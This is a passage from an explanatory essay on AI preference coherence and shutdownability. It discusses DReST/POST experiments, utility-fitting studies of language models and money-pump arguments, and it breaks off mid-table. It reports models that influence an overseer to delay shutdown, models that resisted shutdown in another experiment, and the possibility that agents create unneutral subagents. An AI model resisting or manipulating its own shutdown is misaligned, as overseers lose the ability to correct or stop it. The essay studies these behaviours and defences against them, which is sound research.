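The 2024 agents learned a separate table of actions for each grid, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to a new one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 with unfamiliar layouts.

| Training | Usefulness, training grids | Usefulness, new grids | Neutrality, new grids |
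| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

DReST agents did better than ordinary agents on the new grids, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorizing its training grids. If so, other sources of randomness might help just as much, and the advantage would have little to do with preferential gaps. The researchers also tried 48 combinations of training settings for the PPO agents trained with DReST but only 18 for those trained with the ordinary reward, which may account for some of the difference.

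PPO agents were much more neutral in new grids when their training grids were more varied. Agents trained on only 34 distinct grids scored 0.52 on neutrality in new grids after 20 million steps. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the training grids raised their score to 0.81.

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of a button and two coins. On 1,000 new prompts, the model trained with the ordinary reward always pressed the button. The DReST model pressed it 436 times and always took the best coin for the length it chose. The new prompts differed from the training prompts only in the coins' values and the order of the options.

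The June 2026 version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a harder test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt offers two short options and two long ones, with one option in each pair better than the other. The test tasks come from families that the models never saw in training. Before training, Qwen chose a long option with an average probability of 0.995, and Llama with 0.789. After training, these probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502, and both models almost never chose the worse option of either length. Average neutrality was above 0.99 for both, which means they split almost evenly between long and short on individual prompts, not just on average across prompts.

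### Why random choice does not reveal a gap

Thornley and his co-authors define a preference as choosing one option every time, and a lack of preference as choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues defend this definition with the example of a person who picks A over B 70% of the time. If the person preferred A, they would be deliberately choosing the worse option in the other 30% of cases. But the person might sometimes pick B by mistake, and a system might likewise prefer A but choose it unreliably. Even if the definition is right, an agent that lacks a preference may just be indifferent.

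The small Llama model's stated reasons don't help explain its choices, because they come after its answer and may just justify whichever option it picked. When it presses the button, its stated reason is that the more valuable coin is the best choice. When it doesn't, its stated reason may be that pressing would bring no advantage.

A sweetening test is more informative. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. Suppose that over many trials an agent picks A+ over A 95% of the time, but splits evenly between A and B and also between A+ and B. A rival explanation is that the agent has a single utility scale and makes random errors, with the same amount of noise in every comparison. In that case an even split means equal utilities, so A and A+ would both have the same utility as B, and the agent should split evenly between A and A+ instead of picking A+ 95% of the time.

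The table compares the pattern with three versions of the error explanation, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve.

| Choice | Pattern to explain | Constant noise, B equal to A | Constant noise, B midway between A and A+ | Noise 33 times larger for eggs against albums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+ over A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 95% | 79% | 52% |

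A hundred trials of each choice would be enough to reject both versions with constant noise. The last version is much harder to reject, because it takes about 2,500 trials to distinguish 52% from 50% with any confidence. Increasing the bonus is a better test. If the agent compares eggs with albums on one very noisy scale, a bonus worth 33 times as much should make it choose the egg 95% of the time. An agent that satisfies POST would keep choosing long and short runs equally often, however large the bonus.

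The 2024 experiments contain all three comparisons. DReST agents chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1. Between either of these and a short run with a coin worth 1, they sometimes chose the long run and sometimes the short one. But the comparisons come from two different grids, with separate agents trained on each. The researchers acknowledge this and expect a single agent trained on several grids to show the same pattern. Until one does, these results don't establish that any single agent has a gap.

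The language models provide better evidence, because one model answers every prompt. The small Llama model split its choices fairly evenly between the short and long options across many pairs of coin values, yet it never took the smaller of two coins when both runs were the same length. If two prompts offer the same short option but long options of different values, an even split on both is the sweetening pattern. A direct test would keep the short option fixed, raise the value of the long one in small and large steps, and report the split at each step.

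Even then, an observer can redescribe the agent's preferences as complete. The DReST reward divides what the agent collects by the most it could collect in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run get the same score. An observer who describes both outcomes as "the best available for this length" can say that the agent is indifferent between them. Someone who treats the whole series of runs as one outcome can also call a perfectly trained DReST agent an expected utility maximizer, since its policy has the highest expected reward over the series. The agent's preferences have a gap only if the outcomes are individual runs, described by their length and what the agent collects.

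### Paying to influence shutdown

One objection is that an agent satisfying POST might choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown, which would be dangerous. Thornley and colleagues reply that a capable agent will rarely be able to choose exactly how long it runs. For example, the chance of early shutdown might be 1% if the agent resists and 99% if it doesn't. The agent is then choosing between lotteries over run lengths, and POST alone doesn't determine which it will choose.

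Thornley and colleagues fill this gap in the argument with further conditions. The most important is that an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. In one example, an ice cream shop uses a wheel to pick your flavor. On Mondays you can choose a flavor or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you have to spin it but can bribe the server to make one flavor more likely. If you choose at random on Mondays and pay a bribe on Tuesdays, you are wasting money, because you could have had that flavor more often for free by choosing it more often on Mondays. Thornley and colleagues expect training to remove this kind of waste. They rely on the premise behind coherence arguments, that capable agents avoid needless loss, but they use it to keep gaps in the agent's preferences harmless instead of closing them.

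Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, derives a more exact rule called Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility of an action for each possible length, adds these up, and ignores how likely each length is. One of Cullen and colleagues' test prompts shows what this means:

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average coins | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
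| Leave the overseer alone | 90% chance, 21 coins | 10% chance, 46 coins | 23.5 | 67 |
| Influence the overseer | 25% chance, 8 coins | 75% chance, 30 coins | 24.5 | 38 |

An agent that maximizes expected coins influences the overseer, but one that follows Neutrality+ doesn't, because doing so would get it fewer coins at either length. Cullen and colleagues compare the Neutrality+ agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

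This rule violates independence as well as completeness. Suppose lottery X is an even chance of a short run with 10 coins or a long run with none, and lottery Y is an even chance of a short run with none or a long run with 9. The agent picks X, because 10 is more than 9. Now suppose it gets its chosen lottery only if a fair coin lands heads. On tails it gets no coins, with a 90% chance of a short run and a 10% chance of a long one. Planning to take X now gives it an average of 3.6 coins in short runs and none in long ones, while planning to take Y gives it none in short runs and an average of 7.5 in long ones. The agent therefore plans to take Y, but once the coin lands heads, it prefers X. Unless it is resolute, a seller could exploit it in the same way as the agent with Raiffa's urn.

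Cullen and colleagues gave the small Llama model 100 prompts like the one in the table. The model influenced the overseer 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after DReST. The drop is encouraging, but we would also expect a figure of about 47% if DReST had only taught the model to answer two-option questions at random.

The tests in the June version make this explanation less likely. Influencing shutdown again raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. Before DReST, Qwen influenced shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with 0.42. Afterwards, these probabilities were 0.30 and 0.23. A model that had only become more random would have moved toward 0.5. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen, and from 53% to zero for Llama. How safe this is depends on how someone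 runs the model. If Qwen always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never influence shutdown, but if it samples its answers, it will do so about 30% of the time.

In control tests, Qwen favored influencing shutdown when that raised the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have raised its score at every length, so it may have learned something closer to avoiding interference with shutdown than to neutrality. That might be just as good for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the model has the intended preferences, since a maximizer with a preference against interfering with shutdown would behave in much the same way.

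### Whether the gaps are needed

Thorstad doubts that designers need to accept the drawbacks of gaps in an agent's preferences. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it when asked, which Thorstad explains by distinguishing what the dog prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given the request. Thornley's proof that useful agents will tend to interfere with their shutdown buttons assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered, and some natural responses involve rejecting this assumption. Thorstad also notes that three leading models that had resisted shutdown in an experiment stopped resisting when researchers at Google DeepMind told them exactly how to shut themselves down.

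Another design keeps the agent's preferences complete and gives up continuity. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that an agent can meet the requirements for shutdown if obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over its task. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others, as with lexicographic utilities. If this priority also applies to the probability of obeying, the agent would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make disobedience slightly less likely.

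Their case for incompleteness concerns the human's preferences. They prove that a person who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from those choices, because the person may choose differently the next time. In their model, a machine may stop deferring to someone it considers irrational. Language model developers often collect preferences by making people pick the better of two answers, with no way to say that the two can't be compared. These results are about designs, and they don't show that training would produce a machine with incomplete preferences or that it would keep them.

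### Whether the gaps would last

The experiments show that some networks can learn to choose the length of a run at random and still perform well at each length, including on unfamiliar tasks. But the tasks are tiny, because the grids are at most five squares wide and the language models answer only one multiple-choice question. The researchers plan to try agents that operate computers, where a model might make hundreds of decisions before anyone shuts it down.

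Further training could also undo the effect. In the new grids, every network trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of zero, so applying that reward after DReST might well remove the gaps. Continued DReST training may not fully preserve them either. The PPO agents' neutrality in new grids was 0.81 after 20 million steps and 0.75 after 100 million, though a difference this small could be chance. Researchers could check whether the gaps last by training a DReST model on ordinary tasks and repeating the sweetening test at intervals.

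Another difficulty is that DReST relies on the agent being unable to tell its runs apart. A system that kept notes between runs could earn more reward by alternating between short and long runs instead of choosing at random.

A reader of the June version asked whether an agent that satisfies POST might create other agents that don't. The reply conceded that POST doesn't rule this out. If creating subagents helped at every trajectory length, the agent would create them. But exact copies would be neutral too, and an agent that wanted different subagents would itself face the problem of training them to do what it wants. The agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide them from people who might shut it down. This reasoning applies only in part to an agent that modifies itself, since filling a gap in its own preferences might not require it to give anything up.

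Thornley's group also raises the worry that teaching an agent POST reliably may be as hard as teaching it good goals, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard against bad goals. They suspect POST is easier to teach, because the rule is simple and a trainer can measure the length of a run exactly. They plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

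## Measuring how coherent language models are

Thornley's group tried to give language models preferential gaps. Most developers don't try to produce or remove such gaps, so an ordinary model's choices are some evidence of what training leads to by default. Researchers have tested dozens of models for consistency, and their results appear to conflict, partly because they use "coherent" to mean different things and partly because models answer differently depending on how a question is asked.

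### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported the best-known evidence that models become more coherent as they get larger. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options.

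They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x averages one unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers checked the fitted utilities against choices that they had not used in the fit.

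The utilities predicted these choices better for larger models, and cycles became rarer. An agent that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in larger models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. This is the nearest the study comes to a test of independence, but an imperfect one, because the fitted utilities get their scale from how often the model's choices vary, whereas von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities get theirs from choices between gambles. The two scales may not match, so a model could satisfy all four axioms and still show a large gap, which makes a large gap less informative than a small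 one.

The study's measure of completeness is less useful. It counts a model's preferences as more complete when the model answers more decisively, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies completeness. The prompts also force the model to choose, so they can't directly reveal a preferential gap. If the model splits its answers evenly because of a gap, the fitted function could represent this as equal utilities or as an unusually large variance for one outcome. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out gaps, and a sweetening test would be a better way to look for them.

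### Letting the model decline

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to calculate how a model trades one good for another, and found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries. When all four possible answers favored one country or the other, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others. When the researchers added a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it every time.

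The neutral answers are coherent, since a utility function that values all lives equally fits them perfectly. But the experiment undermines the idea that a forced ranking reveals a value the model holds more generally. It also doesn't establish that the model is indifferent, because an agent with preferential gaps between the countries could give the same answers.

A model's neutral answers don't make its forced ranking irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favoring any country when asked outright. The neutral answer might be a learned response to sensitive questions. A program that has to decide where to send the only rescue team can't answer "no preference", and the ranking might affect its decision.

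Khan and colleagues also asked five models 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often moved the responses by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in human responses to the same survey. They also had the models compare cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. For several of these values, the results changed substantially when the models were asked to give reasons before the rating.

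Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability when they translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options or inserted a long software log. Both findings can be right, because these variations all kept the forced choice, and outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid will keep their places in a ranking even if many close comparisons change.

### A model that always answers B

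Suppose a model answers "B" whichever option has that label. If a tester presents the options in both orders and averages the answers, the model seems to choose each option half the time. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference. They report that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices, and conclude that always giving the same letter is a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't offer that as an answer.

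Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, compare a model that chooses answers by their position to a student who always marks the first answer without reading the question. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas and asked each model every dilemma 40 times. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, 20 with the options in each order. They then reran some of the models in setups that allowed more reasoning.

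| Model | How the researchers ran it | Dilemmas with the same majority letter in both orders | Decisiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct access, no reasoning | 39% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct access, with reasoning | 22% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Client with a small output budget | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Direct access, with reasoning | 22% | 0.63 |

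Decisiveness is 0 if the model splits evenly between the two options on every dilemma, and 1 if it always chooses the same option. A model that answered at random would have the same majority letter in both orders about a third of the time.

When these models could reason, they chose between the options on their merits much more often, whereas we might expect indifferent models to stay indifferent. The reasoning may have created new preferences, and Won and colleagues don't treat the reasoned answers as the models' true values. But the even splits in the restricted settings were not good evidence of indifference.

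Averaging can also hide the fact that a model can be made to lose money. If a model always answers B when it has no clear preference, a seller can make the single-souring pump work by listing the album as option B in the first choice and the egg with a dollar less as option B in the second. The average makes the model look indifferent, but anyone who controls the order of the options can exploit it, unless the model takes account of what it has already turned down.

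### Transitivity and independence

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. The models consistently rejected a portfolio that was worse on both counts. Their choices were also highly transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several others. The task was easy in that two numbers completely described each portfolio.

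Two other scores in the study don't measure what their names suggest. "Completeness" is the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on the menu. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.758 because it sometimes gave answers that weren't on the menu, not because it had a preferential gap. "Independence" measures whether adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changes the odds between the original two. This differs from the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns mixing the same lottery into both options. Independence scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, so this kind of inconsistency was common. The extra portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favored one option, and Buchanan and Foster expect this to matter only when the model is close to indifferent.

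*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether language models satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. But some of the tasks stated a clear goal, and a model told to maximize profit can satisfy the independence axiom by calculating expected profit, which is evidence of its competence more than of what it prefers. The reasoning models also tended to maximize expected gains without such an instruction, which is stronger evidence of what they prefer.

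The same study found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, strongly preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds. This alone doesn't violate the axioms, since the model may have thought the unknown odds were worse than even. To show a violation, a tester would have to offer bets on both colors, as with Ellsberg's urn. If the model preferred the known odds each time, no single probability could explain its choices.

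Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found the strongest evidence against a single ranking. They asked seven open-weight models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair. Suppose a model has one ranking, and every item has the same kind of random noise. If it usually chooses i over j and j over k, then

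P(i over k) ≥ max( P(i over j), P(j over k) )

Chawla and colleagues found more violations than this kind of noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They still found this excess when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

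The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can violate the inequality too. But it can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, because the outcome with the higher average utility should always be chosen more than half the time. The two studies are still compatible, because Chawla and colleagues used smaller models than the largest in *Utility Engineering* and items that were much more alike.

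Their explanation is that a model may switch between several rankings, each of which is transitive. Suppose a model picks one of these at random for every answer:

- apple, banana, carrot
- banana, carrot, apple
- carrot, apple, banana

It will then choose an apple over a banana, a banana over a carrot, and a carrot over an apple, each two thirds of the time. The majority choices form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one.

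A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than one ranking. The effective number of rankings varied by model and task. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the runaway car and about three for the jokes, while for DeepSeek-R1 14B it was nearly five for the car. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect different systems of value in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 also needed about three rankings to compare city populations, a question of fact. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit used only one ranking, so a mixture doesn't explain the intransitivity in those cases.

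An earlier test of ten Llama versions, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), found only a few clear violations of transitivity in choices between gambles. All of them came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, not from the base models. In most cases, a mixture of transitive rankings was also the preferred description of the models' choices.

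### Losing money and earning rewards

No published study seems to have run a money pump on a current model. Economists can, however, estimate how much money a person's inconsistent choices could cost them. Suppose apples cost £2 and bananas £1 one week, and the prices swap the next. A shopper buys four apples in the first week and four bananas in the second, spending £8 each time. Each week, the other basket would have cost only £4, so the choices are inconsistent unless the shopper's tastes changed. A trader who bought each basket when it cost £4 and sold it to the shopper when it cost £8 would make £8 on £16 of sales.

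*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) applies an index of this kind to supermarket purchases. The underlying consistency condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, applies when a shopper's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that they like basket X at least as much as basket Y. It requires that X cost at least as much as Y at the time the shopper bought Y. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that a utility function fits the purchases if and only if they meet this condition. A similar index for language models would be more informative than a count of cycles, since a model with many cycles among options it values almost equally might lose very little.

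Whether a model acts on the preferences it states also matters. Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence of this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though these answers are still stated choices, not actions.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas, and these predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the work without knowing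 which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often the first won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. An agent that valued the high-ranked outcome more and believed the offer should have tried harder to win it. The models could have done better work, since a plea for effort improved it. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but they produced worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the consequences. The fitted utilities described the models' answers well but didn't explain how hard they worked. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues,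 that found models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### "Incoherence" as inconsistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They generally ran each task at least 30 times with the same model and divided its error into two parts:

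error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose as models got larger, and that trend was noisy.

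None of this measures violations of the expected utility axioms. An agent that always pays to trade around the same cycle of fruits makes the same choices every time, so it has no variance and its error-incoherence is zero. An expected utility maximizer that doesn't know the answer to a question may be indifferent between four guesses and pick a different one each time, which gives it high variance.

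Error-incoherence can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.06. The larger model's answers vary less, but its error-incoherence is 75%, compared with 25% for the small one. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection, and adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, agreed about the broken model and replied that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up in the results as bias. A commenter on the same post, apparently another member of the team, accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

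*The Hot Mess of AI* originally used the term "incoherence", as in its conference abstract, but the revised text uses "error-incoherence". The findings are relevant to whether a model will steadily pursue one wrong goal through a long task, but they are not evidence about whether some utility function fits the model's preferences.

### Weights, characters and runs

A language model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can produce many characters depending on the prompt, and each character can appear in many separate runs. A claim that "the model" is coherent could be about the weights, a character, or a single run.

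A model's weights alone don't seem to determine one set of preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Qwen3-4B normally followed expected value closely, but when Tak and colleagues prompted it to feel fear, it almost never gambled. Khan and colleagues found that even small changes of role can matter, since models rated some cover letters differently as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

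*Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing a role and testing consistency within it. This is a reasonable way to study a single role, and it avoids counting differences between roles as contradictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory of revealed preference presumes a single agent, so a tester has to decide what to treat as the agent before applying it. But inconsistency between roles could cost a model's owner money. If a company uses the same weights to run a cautious investor and a bold one, a trader could buy a risky asset from the first at a low price and sell it to the second at a higher one.

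Even a fixed character may behave differently within one run than across many. For example, the earlier model with three rankings of fruit might start with an apple and be offered a carrot for it, then a banana for the carrot, then an apple for the banana, at a penny per swap. If the model picks a new ranking for each offer, it has a (2/3)³ chance, or about 30%, of accepting all three and losing three pence. If it picks one ranking at the start of the conversation and keeps it, it never accepts all three.

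A tester who asks each question in a fresh session gets three majorities of two thirds in both cases. Buchanan and Foster isolated every question in this way to keep earlier prompts from affecting later answers. That is sensible for measuring a default preference, but it gives the model no chance to avoid losses by remembering what it chose or turned down earlier. To find out whether a model is exploitable, a tester would have to make it a series of offers within one run, with something at stake, and compare the results with those from separate runs.

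### What a trend would show

The trend in *Utility Engineering* and the benefit of reasoning that Tak and colleagues found are both what we would expect if the predictive version of the claim is true, but neither result identifies the cause. Small models may be less consistent only because they misunderstand more of the questions, in which case the trend could level off once models understand them all. Developers can also train preferences into a model directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match a risk attitude they had chosen, and Mazeika and colleagues raised the same model's agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. The prediction would have stronger support if models also became more consistent in long tasks, where they act on their preferences and can lose something.

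Inconsistency that grew with capability would count against the prediction if it was in the models' preferences and not just in their errors. In the careful version of his claim, Yudkowsky predicts that people won't be able to name, in advance, a large inconsistency that a sufficiently optimized agent will display. Testers can already name some inconsistencies in current models, such as favoring one letter or reacting to an irrelevant third option. Most of these seem to matter only when the options are close, so they may not count as large. They would be better evidence against the prediction if they persisted in much more capable models and regularly cost those models' owners money.

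Neither trend is evidence for or against the universal version, which concerns every possible agent. Even if every existing model were perfectly coherent, someone could still build an agent with preferential gaps that follows DSM. Finding that every existing model had cyclic preferences and lost money because of them would fit the universal version, which implies that such agents lose money. Showing that a particular model is a counterexample would take a proof about how it chooses, not just a sample of its answers.

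## Whether training and competition remove exploitable preferences

A money pump shows that an agent with certain preferences could lose something. To predict that capable agents won't have those preferences, we also need a reason to think something will remove them. Training, competition and the agent's own attempts to improve could all do this, but they respond to losses, so a violation of the expected utility axioms that rarely causes a loss may survive all three.

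### How a flaw could disappear

Grace describes three ways exploitable preferences could disappear. An agent may notice and correct its own inconsistency, its makers may correct it, or more consistent rivals may displace the agent. None of these requires anyone to know the axioms of expected utility theory.

Yudkowsky acknowledges on Arbital that some flaws would take too much computation to remove. Suppose an agent says a mathematical statement is 30% likely to be true. When asked how likely it is that the statement and a certain lemma are both true, the agent sees that the lemma would help prove the statement and answers 50%. Two claims can't be more likely together than one of them is alone, but to avoid this mistake the agent would have had to think of every useful lemma before its first answer.

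Yudkowsky allows for an AI that becomes powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, while someone prevents it from improving itself. He gave an 85% probability that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent, and a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimization. Together these imply about a 64% chance that such an agent will appear coherent because of that optimization.

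It is unclear whether an exploitable agent has a reason of its own to change its preferences. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which would leave it a dollar poorer. But its comparisons with the apple imply that $1 and $2 are worth the same, so it may have no reason to mind the loss. Grace acknowledges that an incoherent creature may not have reason to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that such creatures often want to. Arbital's taxi example avoids this problem because the agent in it has coherent preferences about money, even though its preferences between cities are incoherent.

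Makers have a clearer motive to change an AI's preferences, but sometimes because those preferences differ from their own rather than because they are incoherent. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's preferences are consistent, but you would still want to change them. By the same reasoning, an owner with preferential gaps might not object to an AI that shared them.

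Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still show the Allais pattern after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But she adds that computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution just as long. She also says that other forces may have favored inconsistency in people, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit a social animal.

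### What long tasks require

A more recent argument, from a debate on LessWrong, is that whatever carries out a long task must be coherent. An agent with a 1% chance of dropping its aim at each step has only a 13% chance of keeping it through 200 steps. At 0.1% per step, the chance of keeping it rises to 82%. Developers who reward finished projects will therefore favor systems that stick to their aims. The argument applies to the whole process that does the work, so a language model's weights needn't have consistent preferences of their own.

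A skeptic in the debate argued that people become capable and coherent through different activities. They become capable by earning money, befriending powerful people and studying, and coherent by reflecting on what they have really wanted over the years, for example on long walks. Some people spend their lives on such reflection and accomplish little else. An agent with limited computing power has to divide it between learning about the world and examining itself. People and language models also pick up a tangle of habits from others long before they can reflect on them.

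Another participant replied that coherence only requires an agent to avoid actions that get it less of everything it wants than another available action would, so an agent can be coherent without devoting its life to one purpose. This definition is closer to what coherence arguments are about and answers much of the skeptic's case, but it also weakens the conclusion. An agent that follows DSM can stick to a plan for 200 steps and still have preferential gaps. Long tasks also put no pressure on preferences that never affect them. A coding agent might prefer project A to B, B to C and C to A, and still finish whichever project its owner assigns.

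### When a flaw costs less than its repair

Bales argues that immunity to money pumps would benefit an AI less than we might expect and have greater drawbacks. Someone who wants to exploit an AI's cyclic preferences has to know about them and be able to supply the goods. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit it. Chance events could also lead to a ruinous series of choices, but that is a reason to fix only the flaws that are likely to come up.

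Fraudsters also exploit people by feeding them false information, and investors profit from others who know less about the market. An AI that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to both.

These points are weaker if exploiters can search for flaws. A trader who finds a money pump that works will repeat it. If a company runs a million copies of the same model, the pump may work on all of them. Bales leaves open whether AI systems will face more exploitation than people do, for example because an adversary gets hold of their source code.

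Developers could put the effort needed to make an AI's preferences consistent into something more useful, such as improving its financial reasoning. Consistency can also take too much computation. An agent that distinguishes 30 yes-or-no features of the world has more than a billion possible states to consider (2³⁰). With ten features it has only 1,024, but it ignores differences that may matter. Bales accepts that an agent might approximate expected utility maximization with less computation.

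Removing cyclic preferences has a further drawback for an AI that trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying for something worse.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation probably pushes AI systems toward expected utility maximization, mainly in situations that they often encounter or where exploitation is a serious risk. He cites Wei Dai for the point that training covers only some situations, so a system may be less consistent in unfamiliar ones. But training on a wide enough range of situations might produce a system that explicitly calculates expected utilities and could keep doing so in new situations.

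Designers may also leave an inconsistency in an AI on purpose. Eric Drexler suggested making AI systems safer by optimizing them to use little computing power, which could leave some inconsistencies in place because removing them would take too much computation. Peter Eckersley proposed an AI that handles moral uncertainty by letting a randomly chosen subagent, representing one moral theory, make each decision. Neither arrangement is necessarily stable, because a competitor who uses more computing power may get a better system, and one of Eckersley's subagents might use its turn to rebuild the whole AI around its own theory.

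### Boards that vote by majority

Company boards operate under commercial pressure, yet many use a decision rule that can produce cycles. In Bales's example, three directors vote on proposals X, Y and Z.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
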